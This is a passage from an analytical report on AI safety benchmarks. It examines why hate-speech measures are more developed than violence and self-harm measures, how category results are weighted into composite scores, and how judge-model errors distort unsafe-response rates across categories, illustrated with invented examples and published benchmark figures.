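Hate is ahead of self-harm in both African languages but not in French. Unlike French, Swahili has native data on misinformation, because researchers collected tweets about an election. Coverage therefore depends partly on what local researchers care about.

The table has no row for violence in general. One resource contains 14 Hausa prompts about physical violence against individuals, and a model refused only about 40% of them, compared with about 90% of the English versions. But Onuoha and colleagues could not count these prompts under any category, because their extremism category covers only ideological or communal violence. The audit is also small, and only one person rated each dataset in each language.

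### A target that readers can see

A defining feature of hate speech, the reference to a protected group, is usually in the text itself. Whether a text contributes to violence or self-harm depends more on who wrote it, why, and what happens next. If this difference explains the categories' uneven development, hate speech should be easier to define briefly and to write test items for.

There is some evidence for both predictions. Of the definitions Wang and colleagues reviewed, 60% specify the basis for the hatred, such as religion or ethnicity, while only 36% mention intent. In the Cisco experiment, different definitions of hate produced nearly identical labels, while different definitions of non-violent crime did not. A list of groups also makes it easy to produce test items. Röttger and colleagues give the example of HolisticBias, a test of social bias that combines 26 sentence templates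 with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. A similar list for self-harm would probably change how serious each sentence is.

Suicide content is hard to classify partly because its harm depends on the reader. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) sorts Korean posts into five classes according to legality and the harm they could do to readers. Its "potentially harmful" class covers posts that may trigger self-harm in some people but have no effect on others, or even help them, and an annotator can't tell from the post which kind of person will read it.

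However, hate speech may look visible in the text partly because researchers chose to consider only the text. European hate speech law concerns incitement, and Srba, Lenzini and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, point out that a post alone seldom shows whether it incited anyone. Bäumler and colleagues defined hate speech by its content and form because classifiers usually can't assess a writer's intentions or the effect on victims. Researchers could have simplified the violence category in the same way, for example by counting only explicit threats against a person.

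A visible target doesn't make hate easy to detect, either. Hatebase, an online dictionary, lists hateful terms in 95 languages. But in one study that Srba and colleagues cite, annotators classed as hate speech only a small percentage of the posts that a dictionary of this kind had flagged. Threats also count against this explanation, because they are often as explicit as hate, but OpenAI's classifier scored much lower on them.

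### A decade of social media research

Social media companies needed to moderate abuse long before chatbots became popular, and computer scientists built datasets to help them. *Detecting Abusive Language on Online Platforms* (Nakov, Nayak and colleagues, 2021) describes hate speech as by far the most studied problem in this field. Some of the work was done through shared tasks, in which organisers give many teams the same data and compare their systems.

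| Year | Shared task or competition | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Toxic Comment Classification Challenge | Almost 160,000 Wikipedia comments in six classes, including "threat" and "identity hate" |
| 2018 | GermEval | Offensive language in German |
| 2018 and 2020 | TRAC | Aggression in English and Hindi, and later Bengali |
| 2019 | HatEval | Hate speech in English and Spanish |
| 2019 | HASOC | Offensive language in English, German and Hindi |
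| 2019 and 2020 | OffensEval | Offensive language, at first in 14,000 English tweets and later in five languages |
| 2020 | Hateful Memes Challenge | More than 10,000 memes |

The hate category may be more developed because researchers started on it earlier and had more chances to find mistakes. An early lead can also last because later researchers reuse data. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 language-model safety datasets from 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. They don't say how much of the reused material concerned hate.

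Platforms' needs can't fully explain what researchers chose to study. Nakov and colleagues found that Facebook, Twitter and Google had rules on violence and self-harm as well as hate. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) described hate and toxic language as widely studied but still found little research on other content that platforms moderate, such as posts about illegal drugs.

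The main problem with this explanation is that self-harm had shared tasks too. *MindSET* (2025) describes suicide prevention tasks from CLPsych, a workshop series on language and clinical psychology, and tasks from the eRisk project on detecting mental health problems early. Some of this work used graded labels. *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (2019) describes a set that runs from "green", for posts a moderator can safely ignore, to "crisis", for posts where someone is at risk of harm.

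But these tasks measured the danger to the writer, which is of limited use for deciding whether a chatbot's response is harmful. Park and colleagues say their task was the first to rate how harmful suicide content is to its readers. What researchers measure therefore seems to matter as much as how long they have studied a category. Threats were also studied early, as one of the six classes in the 2018 competition, but did not become a large field of their own.

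A lot of research doesn't guarantee a good measure. Of the 135 hate datasets, 23 have no definition, and at least 77 begin with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post is hateful. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus improved on this because Kennedy and colleagues borrowed methods from psychology and education. Several years of shared tasks might never have produced its measurement scale.

### Laws that made platforms act

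In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to a code of conduct with the European Commission that called for them to remove or block illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) followed in 2017, with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically broke its rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act had largely replaced NetzDG by 2024. Duties like these might have pushed companies to pay for classifiers, which need definitions and labelled data.

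Laws on threats and assisted suicide are often older, but they mostly punish the person who makes the threat or helps with the suicide. A court can spend weeks on one case and hear evidence about what the defendant meant. A platform that has 24 hours to deal with a report needs a rule that moderators can apply quickly to many posts. This difference could explain why the older laws did not produce similar datasets.

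South Korea is a partial test, because it made spreading harmful suicide content illegal in 2019. According to Park and colleagues, a single official and fewer than a thousand volunteers were still monitoring it several years later. Their dataset appeared five years after the law and has only 452 items. The law did supply one of the dataset's class boundaries, since the most serious of its five classes is "illegal".

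There is reason to doubt that law explains why the measurement of hate speech is more developed than that of other categories. Researchers were publishing work on hate speech detection by 2013, before the European code. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024) found that researchers at American institutions had published the most datasets, although the United States has no comparable duty and its constitution protects most hate speech. American researchers may still have responded to European pressure on American companies. Italian and German are the most common languages after English in the review by Wang and colleagues, which also gives the legal explanation some support.

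A more serious objection is that the laws cover more than hate. NetzDG applied to a list of existing crimes that included threats and depictions of violence as well as incitement to hatred, and the Digital Services Act covers all illegal content. Neither law can explain on its own why the hate category developed ahead of the threats category, although the 2016 code might, because it dealt only with hate.

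These laws also seem to have had little effect on the platforms. Tonneau and colleagues took a sample of tweets from September 2022 and checked five months later whether they were still online. Twitter or the users themselves had removed only 20.4% of the hateful ones, and the rate was no higher in German than in languages without a similar law. The researchers suggest that the law may have had little effect because its fines punished poor reporting and procedures rather than failures to remove posts. A law could still encourage research without changing how many posts are removed, so this evidence weakens the legal explanation but doesn't refute it.

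The United Kingdom may soon provide a better test of whether legal duties lead to better measures. Since March 2025, its Online Safety Act has required platforms to deal with illegal hate, threats and encouragement of suicide under the same set of duties. If such duties improve measurement, research on threats and suicide content should now be catching up. Wang and colleagues could not have captured this effect because they finished their search a month before the duties began.

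### Experts and data outside computer science

Clinicians, public health researchers and police forces know a lot about self-harm and violence, but much of their evidence is in confidential records. This would explain why self-harm has good clinical scales but few public datasets. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022) attributes the shortage to concerns about privacy and anonymity, which it traces to the stigma of suicide. Only two of the suicide datasets in the review by Puspo and colleagues are clearly public. Park and colleagues kept their dataset small because labelling such material distresses annotators, and they share it only after an ethical check.

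Some of the barriers also affect hate speech research. *MindSET* reports that many mental health datasets are now unusable because they relied on Pushshift, a service for collecting Reddit posts that Reddit has since restricted. In hate speech research, Tonneau and colleagues can share their labels and tweet IDs, but Twitter's terms don't allow them to share the text.

Researchers can sometimes obtain clinical data. Three of the public datasets that Puspo and colleagues list come from Chinese clinical interviews or medical records, though they concern depression and anxiety rather than suicide. Datasets with restricted access also tended to receive more citations per year than public ones. This may be because more of them are in English and come from clinics, but it still shows that researchers can make good use of data they can't publish.

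Privacy is an even weaker explanation for short definitions. The questions in the Columbia screener are public, and a company could use them to distinguish a wish to be dead from a suicide plan without seeing any patient's records. Privacy explains only part of the violence category. Police files on dangerous people are confidential, but violent threats on social media are as public as hate speech, and Chen and colleagues labeled 30,000 posts.

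### Categories made for filtering text

Many categories in chatbot tests resemble those that companies use to filter text, where the question is whether people should see a message. That is often the main question for hate, because much of the harm comes from reading the insult. For violence, it may matter more whether a response helps someone carry out an attack, and for self-harm, whether the chatbot responds well to a person in distress.

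If this explains the gap, most categories should describe text rather than users, and Egal and Taskin found that most do. We would also expect new datasets to keep older categories even when they fit badly. Onuoha and colleagues found this in translated resources, which adopt entire English taxonomies. Their own six categories come from a professional association for trust and safety, the field that includes content moderation, and none covers an ordinary assault.

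Self-harm measures should also improve once researchers design them for chatbots, and there are signs of this. Tan and colleagues label what a good reply would do, and MLCommons plans to add grades of suicidal ideation to its self-harm prompts. But both came after large numbers of distressed people had started using chatbots, and that would probably have drawn researchers to the subject anyway.

But filtering does not always lead to a more developed category for hate than for violence. Film classification boards have graded violence for decades to decide who may watch it. A filter's purpose is a good explanation for why its self-harm category suits chatbots badly, but a weaker one for why a definition is only one sentence long. This explanation also overlaps with the social media one, since many of the filters were made for social media.

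### Two test cases

Child sexual abuse material has detailed legal definitions but almost no open data. United States federal law lists the kinds of sexual conduct that count, and courts in England sort images into three categories of severity. Because possessing the images is a crime, researchers can't collect and share them as they would tweets. Companies often use digital fingerprints to detect images that authorised organisations have already identified.

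This case suggests that a category can have a clear definition or a graded scale without open data. It also shows that law can develop a category when the material itself is the crime. The legal guidance still may not apply to chatbots, because a scale for images can't be used to grade a written answer that helps someone gain a child's trust.

Scams are a test of whether strong enforcement leads to a good measure. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that a scam was 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than a neutral tweet, after adjusting for other differences in the tweets and their authors. For hate speech, the difference was close to zero. Fraud is also illegal nearly everywhere. Yet the study's kappa figures, given earlier, were much lower for scams than for adult content, and the rarity of scams explains only part of the gap.

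A likely reason for the rest is that the text often doesn't show whether a message is a scam. "Pay £2 to release your parcel" reads the same whether it comes from a courier or a thief. Platforms can probably act anyway because they can examine the account and the link, which annotators often can't. Scams therefore support the explanation based on visible features and suggest that neither law nor enforcement is enough to produce a category that people can apply to text.

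### Which explanations survive

No study found so far tests these five causes against one another, so ranking them is a matter of judgement. A visible target and the long history of social media research seem to explain most of why the hate category is more developed. The target made hate easier to label from text alone, and the shared tasks rewarded researchers for doing so. The purpose of filters helps explain why work on self-harm transferred poorly to chatbots. Privacy explains some of the shortage of open self-harm data, but little about the definitions. Law is the least convincing general cause, though it clearly matters for child sexual abuse material.

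A study could separate some of these causes by using the dates of new laws. Researchers would count datasets, definitions and graded scales for several categories in several countries, before and after each law. Suppose that Korean datasets on harmful suicide content rose from one in the five years before the 2019 law to five in the five years after it, while Korean hate datasets rose from three to five. The estimated effect of the law would be:

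(5 − 1) − (5 − 3) = 2 datasets

Subtracting the growth in hate datasets removes the effect of a general rise in research. The estimate assumes that both categories would otherwise have grown by the same number of datasets. Because the counts are so small, a single country would prove very little, so the study would need many countries, along with the dates of shared tasks and of any data restrictions.

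An experiment would better test the visible-target explanation. Researchers could write equally detailed definitions of hate, violence and self-harm, then ask annotators to label the same texts with and without information about the writer and the text's purpose. The explanation would gain support if this information changed far fewer labels for hate than for violence or self-harm. Researchers could also write one set of definitions for a filter and another for judging chatbot responses, to see whether the gap between the categories depends on how the definitions are used.

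## How category results are combined into one safety score

Suppose that researchers eventually learned to measure hate, violence and self-harm equally well. Anyone who wanted a single safety score would still have to decide how much each category counts. Most such scores are weighted averages:

S = Σ w_c s_c

Here s_c is the result for category c, such as its unsafe-response rate, w_c is the category's weight, and Σ means adding over all categories. The weights add up to 1. If a chatbot responds unsafely to 2% of hate prompts and 6% of self-harm prompts, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, its score is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3%.

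### How pooling sets the weights

Evaluators often skip the choice of weights by pooling, which means counting the unsafe responses in all categories together and dividing by the total number of prompts. But pooling produces weights too. If category c has n_c prompts and u_c unsafe responses, and the whole test has N prompts, then

Σ u_c ÷ N = Σ (n_c ÷ N) × (u_c ÷ n_c)

The last bracket is the category's unsafe-response rate, so n_c ÷ N is the category's weight. Each category counts in proportion to its number of prompts, regardless of how important the evaluators think it is.

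Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark has many templated hate prompts, so pooling would give hate 63% of the weight and self-harm about 4%. If Vidgen and colleagues had added more protected groups to the templates, the weight of hate would have risen without anyone deciding that hate mattered more.

A category without a test has a weight of zero in the combined score. Six of the 13 categories in version 0.5 had no test. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed document such blind spots, so readers often can't tell what a combined score leaves out.

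### Two invented systems

The following example is invented. Evaluators give two chatbots the same 1,000 prompts.

| Category | Prompts | System A, unsafe | System B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 600 | 1% (6 responses) | 4% (24) |
| Violence | 300 | 2% (6) | 3% (9) |
| Self-harm | 100 | 20% (20) | 2% (2) |
| **All prompts pooled** | 1,000 | **3.2%** (32) | **3.5%** (35) |
| **Equal category weights** | | **7.7%** | **3.0%** |

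System A is safer if the evaluators pool the prompts, and System B is safer if they average the three category rates.

The pooled result depends on compensation, in which a good result in one category cancels a bad result in another. Hate has six times the weight of self-harm, so a lead of one percentage point on hate cancels a six-point deficit on self-harm. System A is 3 points better on hate and 18 points worse on self-harm. These differences cancel, so its overall lead comes entirely from being 1 point better on violence.

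A's lead depends on how many prompts each category contains. If the evaluators had written 120 self-harm prompts instead of 100, and both systems had kept the same rates, A would be unsafe on 3.53% of all prompts and B on 3.47%, so B would rank as safer.

A's overall lead could also easily be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference between the pooled rates is about 1.5 points either way, five times the size of the lead, so the evaluators have almost no evidence that A is better overall. They do have good evidence that A is worse on self-harm, where the difference is 18 points and the margin of error is about 8.

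Statisticians have argued about such totals for decades, mostly in connection with country rankings. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard guide to combining several measures into a single index. It describes all weights as value judgements, even those that come from a statistical method. It also identifies the common mistake of choosing weights to show how important each component is, when in a weighted average they determine how much a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. Someone who gives self-harm 10% of the weight may mean only that it is one concern among several. But if hate has 60%, a one-point fall in hate failures cancels out a six-point rise in self-harm failures.

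### Other methods on the same numbers

| Method | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled prompts | 3.2% | 3.5% | A |
| Equal category weights | 7.7% | 3.0% | B |
| Severity weights of 1 for hate, 2 for violence and 3 for self-harm | 10.8% | 2.7% | B |
| Worst category | 20% | 4% | B |
| Minimum standard of at most 5% unsafe in every category | Fails on self-harm | Passes | B |
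| Number of categories in which the system is better | 2 | 1 | A |
| Profile without a total | 1%, 2%, 20% | 4%, 3%, 2% | The reader decides |

B ranks higher in most rows because the invented numbers include one very bad result, which most of these methods penalize. With other numbers, B could easily rank lower in most rows.

The OECD warns that **equal weights** can disguise the lack of any real basis for the weighting. They also give a subject more weight when the taxonomy divides it into more categories. Suppose the taxonomy split hate into six categories, one for each type of protected group, and each system kept its hate rate in all six. Equal weighting of the eight categories would then put A ahead, at 3.5% against 3.6%.

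Overlapping categories cause a similar problem. If a chatbot's hate and harassment rates always rise and fall together, counting both may count one tendency twice. A high correlation doesn't prove this, though, so someone has to look at what the categories contain. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still measure different things.

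Severity weights can make a dangerous reply about self-harm count more than an insult. The weights in the table are arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. Reversing them, so that hate counts three times as much as self-harm, still leaves B ahead by 3.3% to 4.5%.

A weight for a whole category counts every failure in it equally. Evaluators could instead weight each response by severity, counting a mild failure as 0.1, for example, and the most serious kind as 1. If A's 20 self-harm failures were all mild and B's two were both of the most serious kind, the systems would tie at 2. This is fairer, but it requires a severity scale whose numbers reflect how harmful each response is. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks often use ordered levels without showing that each step up represents a similar increase in harm. Weighting responses across categories is harder still, because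 a level 3 for hate would have to be about as bad as a level 3 for self-harm. Yu and colleagues also suggest adjusting results for how often real users make each kind of request, which would add another set of weights.

Using **the worst category** as the overall score prevents a company from offsetting a 20% failure rate on self-harm with good results elsewhere. But the rule ignores every other category, so B could let its violence and self-harm rates rise to 4% without affecting its score. The score also depends entirely on one measure, which may be the least trustworthy. If the judge had wrongly flagged compassionate replies as unsafe, A's entire score would be based on that mistake.

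**A minimum standard** works well when some failure rates are unacceptable. Someone has to choose each threshold, and the choice can heavily affect the result. B passes if the threshold is 5%, but both systems fail if it is 3%. A pass is also uncertain when a category has few test responses. With two unsafe responses out of 100, B's true self-harm rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

The OECD recommends another kind of method when a gain in one area should never make up for a loss in another. In its basic form, the method compares systems one category at a time and ignores the size of each difference. Even though chatbot A fails one self-harm prompt in five, this method still ranks it first because it is better in two of the three categories.

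A geometric average multiplies the category scores instead of adding them, so high scores make up for low ones less than they do in an ordinary average. Using it makes little difference here, and the choice of weights matters much more. If we use the share of safe responses and the same weights as in pooling, A scores 96.6% and B scores 96.5%, so A still leads. Chatbots now give safe responses to most test prompts in most categories, and when scores are this close to 100%, the two kinds of average are nearly equal.

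### One number or a profile

People who oppose composite indicators would report the profile without combining the results into one score. According to the OECD, their main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. A profile also lets different users reach different decisions. A company building an app for people with depression would almost certainly choose B, while one that wants a chatbot to help write football forum posts might reasonably prefer A.

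Critics sometimes underrate the case for a single score. A buyer has to choose one chatbot, and so has to weigh the categories somehow. Published weights are at least open to criticism, whereas a manager who glances at a table and picks a favourite may not know what weights they used. In a webinar for statisticians, Mazziotta (2024) said that people can't see more than three dimensions at once, so someone with many indicators has to drop some or combine them. AILuminate has 12 categories, which are harder to read together than three would be.

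A single score is also easier to follow over time and to explain to the public. According to the OECD, a headline figure attracts attention and can make it easier to hold governments to account. The same may be true of AI companies, since few journalists would report a table of 12 rates for each of 20 chatbots. The OECD's handbook doesn't treat the lack of objective weights as a reason to reject composites, provided the whole process is transparent.

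The formula determines whether a score gives developers good incentives. Under pooling, A's developer gains 0.6 points by eliminating either all six hate failures or six of the 20 self-harm failures, and would probably do whichever was cheaper. Under the worst-category rule, only the work on self-harm would improve the score. A company that sees only a pooled total may also struggle to work out what to fix. The handbook warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in one area.

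Whether the combined results measure the same thing also matters. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed defined their subject as having several parts. They advise measuring each part separately, but accept that combining several measures of one concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate. Averaging three imperfect self-harm tests, for example, might cancel some of their separate errors. Averaging self-harm and hate results doesn't have this benefit, because even a good hate test can't correct the errors in a self-harm test.

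These arguments support publishing a total only alongside the category results, the weights, and a check on how much the total depends on those weights. In the invented example, if hate keeps twice the weight of violence, B has the safer total whenever self-harm has more than about 11.5% of the weight. A reader who thinks self-harm deserves a fifth of the weight would therefore prefer B.

### How existing scores are built

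AILuminate gives each system an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system built from open models. "Good", for example, means a system has between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. For "Excellent", fewer than 0.1% of responses may be violations.

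Each of the 12 categories has 1,000 official prompts, so pooling the prompts weights the categories equally, and defamation counts as much as child sexual exploitation. Equal weighting avoids the uneven prompt numbers of version 0.5, but it is still a value judgement that many people would disagree with.

Comparing a chatbot with a reference system partly corrects for differences between categories. If the judge is too strict about self-harm, the reference system's violation rate should rise too, so the chatbot's grade may not drop much. But the comparison can't correct for self-harm prompts that leave out most of what matters, because both systems are tested on the same prompts. The grades also don't show how well MLCommons can measure each hazard.

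HELM Safety, which Stanford University researchers launched in 2024, averages the scores from five existing benchmarks with equal weight. Its main table therefore has a column for each benchmark rather than for each category of harm. One of the five, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 prompts, of which 20 concern suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Those 20 prompts account for 4% of the overall score, which few readers would guess from the table.

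AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 narrow risk categories, which its creators took from government regulations and company policies. An average over all the prompts gives most weight to the subjects that regulators and companies have divided most finely. Results for broader categories are also available. Yu and colleagues quote refusal rates of 95.1% for hate and 97.8% for self-harm for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. These rates don't show whether either category is well defined.

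AI companies also publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an overall rate and results for some categories. The overall "harmless response rate" is the share of prompts, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, for which the model didn't help with the requested harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

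Most of that gap came from one area, illegal drugs. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts in each area beside the overall rate. If the 16 areas had equal numbers, more than half of the 1.67-point gap would correspond to a difference of at least 13 points on drugs:

0.5 × 1.67 × 16 ≈ 13.4

A modest change in the total could thus reflect a very large change in one category. Anthropic says it grades these responses strictly, and that many of the flagged ones discouraged drug use but included details about safer injection. Someone who supports harm reduction might not consider all of them failures. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chatbot, the order reversed, and Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% against 98.54% for Opus 5.

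Anthropic's older *Claude 4.1 System Card* cites a rise in the overall rate from 97.27% to 98.76% as evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 refuses harmful requests more reliably than its predecessor. That is a fair summary of the average, but it doesn't rule out a decline in one category. In a test with 16 equally weighted categories, an increase in one category's unsafe rate from 1% to 9% would change the overall rate by only half a percentage point.

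Anthropic upgraded Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that follows the headings of the new model's card, shows that this card also has a section on harmlessness. OpenAI's report on the October 2025 version of GPT-5 instead lists the categories of forbidden content separately and gives no total, so readers have to supply their own weights.

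### What a category breakdown leaves out

Reporting each category separately would show System A's 20% failure rate, which the pooled score hides. But three percentages in the same format look equally trustworthy, even though one may come from a carefully tested measure and another from a one-sentence definition.

The self-harm results in the Fable 5.1 card show how much a category's score can depend on the test used. Without a system prompt, the model scored 99.30% on single messages about suicide and self-harm, but only 60% on longer conversations. The single-message test checks whether a response could facilitate harm, while the conversation test checks whether the model behaves appropriately from start to finish, which is a much harder standard to meet. A table with one self-harm row could include either number, and the choice would give readers very different impressions of the model.

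Anthropic grades each long conversation with criteria specific to the type of risk, and warns that the scores "should not be compared across categories". Fable 5.1's 84% on child safety conversations therefore doesn't show that the model handles child safety better than self-harm. The warning is also a good reason not to average the two categories' scores.

The 0.34-point margin of error on the 99.30% score covers only chance variation in the results. It does not account for which kinds of prompts were tested, so it would be just as small if every prompt were a blunt request for a method and none came from someone hinting at distress.

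The OECD warns that giving poorly measured categories less weight favours whatever is already easy to measure. That rule would be particularly bad for harm categories. Suppose evaluators gave hate 60% of the weight, violence 30% and self-harm 10%, based only on how well each is measured. These are the pooled weights from the invented example, so A would win again. Self-harm would count for little because researchers had neglected to measure it well, and developers would have less reason to improve how their chatbots handle it.

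It would be better to report importance and quality separately. The table below does this for the invented example, using invented details about the measures.

| Category | System A | System B | Definition | Severity scale | Responses used to check the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1% | 4% | One page, with exclusions | Tested on human ratings | 2,000 |
| Violence | 2% | 3% | One paragraph | None | 300 |
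| Self-harm | 20% | 2% | One sentence | None | None |

The extra columns make the table harder to read, and a buyer in a hurry may ignore them. They also don't show how far off the 20% is, or in which direction. But they show that B's biggest advantage depends on the weakest of the three measures. Before choosing B for that advantage, the buyer could ask to read A's 20 flagged responses, which would probably take less than an hour.

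## When results for two categories can be compared

A buyer can use a results table to compare two chatbots in the same category or two categories for the same chatbot. The second comparison is harder to justify. A chatbot that responds unsafely to 5% of hate prompts and 5% of self-harm prompts may not handle both subjects equally well. The evaluators used different prompts and a different definition of "unsafe" in each category, and the judge may have made more mistakes in one than in the other.

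### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together allow such rates to be compared meaningfully. The conditions rely on a distinction between an estimate, the rate that evaluators observe, and an estimand, the quantity they want to know. If a judge flags 50 of 1,000 responses to self-harm prompts, the estimate is 5%. The estimand, which nobody can observe directly, might be the share of all self-harm requests of a certain kind that would draw a response that actually violates the policy.

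**Conceptual coherence** means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. A medical trial would lack it if researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, and recruiting more patients would not help. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in AI testing. One published comparison used a single response per prompt for one method and the most harmful-looking of 392 responses for the other. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing an unsafe response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is

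1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

**Measurement validity** means that the observed rates measure the estimands well. The prompts have to represent the requests the evaluators care about, and the judge has to apply the definition the evaluators intended.

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about comparing systems and attack methods, so applying their conditions to harm categories extends their argument. Categories are harder to compare because hate and self-harm need different prompts and definitions, while two chatbots can be tested on the same prompts under the same definition.

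Whether the comparison makes sense depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Two rates of 5% can show that the chatbot broke its policy equally often in both tests, if the judge was accurate. They can show that its safeguards are equally strong only if the prompts were also equally hard to answer safely. To conclude that the chatbot does equal harm in both categories, evaluators would need to know how often people make each kind of request and how serious the failures are.

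### How judge errors change a rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true unsafe-response rate is p, the judge correctly flags p × sensitivity of all responses. It also wrongly flags (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of them. Therefore

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

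In the following invented case, one judge reads 1,000 responses in each category.

| | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe-response rate | 4% (40 responses) | 10% (100) |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Unsafe responses flagged | 36 | 40 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 19 | 9 |
| **Observed rate** | **5.5%** | **4.9%** |

The chatbot is two and a half times as likely to fail on self-harm, yet self-harm looks slightly better because the judge misses 60 of the 100 unsafe responses. A judge might miss them if it flagged instructions and open encouragement but passed replies that ignored a user's hints of distress. A larger test would estimate the two misleading rates more precisely but would not correct them.

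Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, since this judge classifies 98% of the hate responses and 93% of the self-harm responses correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is equal. Two systems are each unsafe half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the observed unsafe rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.76 and 0.84 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second.

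Evaluators who know a judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For self-harm, this gives 0.039 ÷ 0.39, or 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

The denominator is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any other error. In the invented case, J is 0.88 for hate and 0.39 for self-harm, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.1 points for hate and 2.6 points for self-harm.

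Measuring the judge's errors once and using the same correction everywhere saves work but can give badly wrong results when the judge is better at grading one model than another, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In a biology comparison, a shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

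The same can happen with categories. In the invented case, applying the hate error rates to self-harm would adjust the self-harm rate from 4.9% to 3.3%. Self-harm would then look 0.7 points better than hate instead of 0.6, when it is really 6 points worse. A judge's average accuracy across all categories is therefore a poor basis for correcting the rate in any one of them.

### Judge accuracy by category

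Some researchers have published judge errors by category. For *SalamahBench*, people labelled 120 Arabic chatbot responses in each category, and three safety classifiers judged the same responses. The counts in this table of safe responses wrongly flagged are derived from the published accuracy figures.

| Judge | Unsafe hate responses caught | Safe hate responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe self-harm responses caught | Safe self-harm responses wrongly flagged |
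|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2 of 42 | 5 of 78 | 14 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| PolyGuard | 7 of 42 | 4 of 78 | 3 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Qwen3Guard | 38 of 42 | 22 of 78 | 55 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Llama Guard 4 missed a larger share of the unsafe hate responses than of the unsafe self-harm responses, and the reverse was true for PolyGuard. Neither category seems harder for every judge, although the samples are small.

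Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten unsafe responses for both hate and self-harm, but it wrongly flagged 28% of the safe hate responses and only 8% of the safe self-harm responses. If 5% of the responses in each category were actually unsafe, these errors would produce observed rates of about 31% for hate and 12.5% for self-harm.

That gap is probably larger than it would be in a normal test, because Qwen3Guard flagged about 48% of the labelled responses across all categories, compared with 4% to 20% of each chatbot's responses in the full benchmark. A sample with so many flagged responses tends to make false alarms look more common, and missed cases less common, than they are.

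*YouthSafe* (2025), a benchmark of risks to young people, also found large differences between judges. In a category that combines self-harm, grooming and mental health, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3 and Perspective API each missed more than 84% of the unsafe examples, while Aegis missed 25%. Self-harm rates for the same responses could therefore differ several-fold depending on which judge is used.

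*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency instead of accuracy. Six language models judged the same responses in English and five other languages. One group of prompts covered violence, self-harm and crime, and the other covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. For five of the judges, alpha for the safety verdict ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 in the first group and from 0.09 to 0.58 in the second. The sixth gave the same verdict on every response in the second group, so it had no alpha there.

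These results suggest that judges are more consistent on blatant harms, but a judge could consistently miss the same veiled threat in all six languages. The study also doesn't separate violence from self-harm. Some of the disagreement was about what "safe" means, which a more accurate judge can't settle. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the responses in the second group unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice.

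### What the MLCommons rates could mean

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) includes a table of unsafe-response rates for eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table covers only the baseline test, in which the researchers sent ordinary hazardous prompts without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Each category had 24 prompts, which produced 192 responses across the eight models.

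| Category | Unsafe-response rate | Unsafe responses out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 10 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 14 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 17 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 22 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 27 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 27 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 34 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 34 |
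| Sexual content | 20.31% | 39 |

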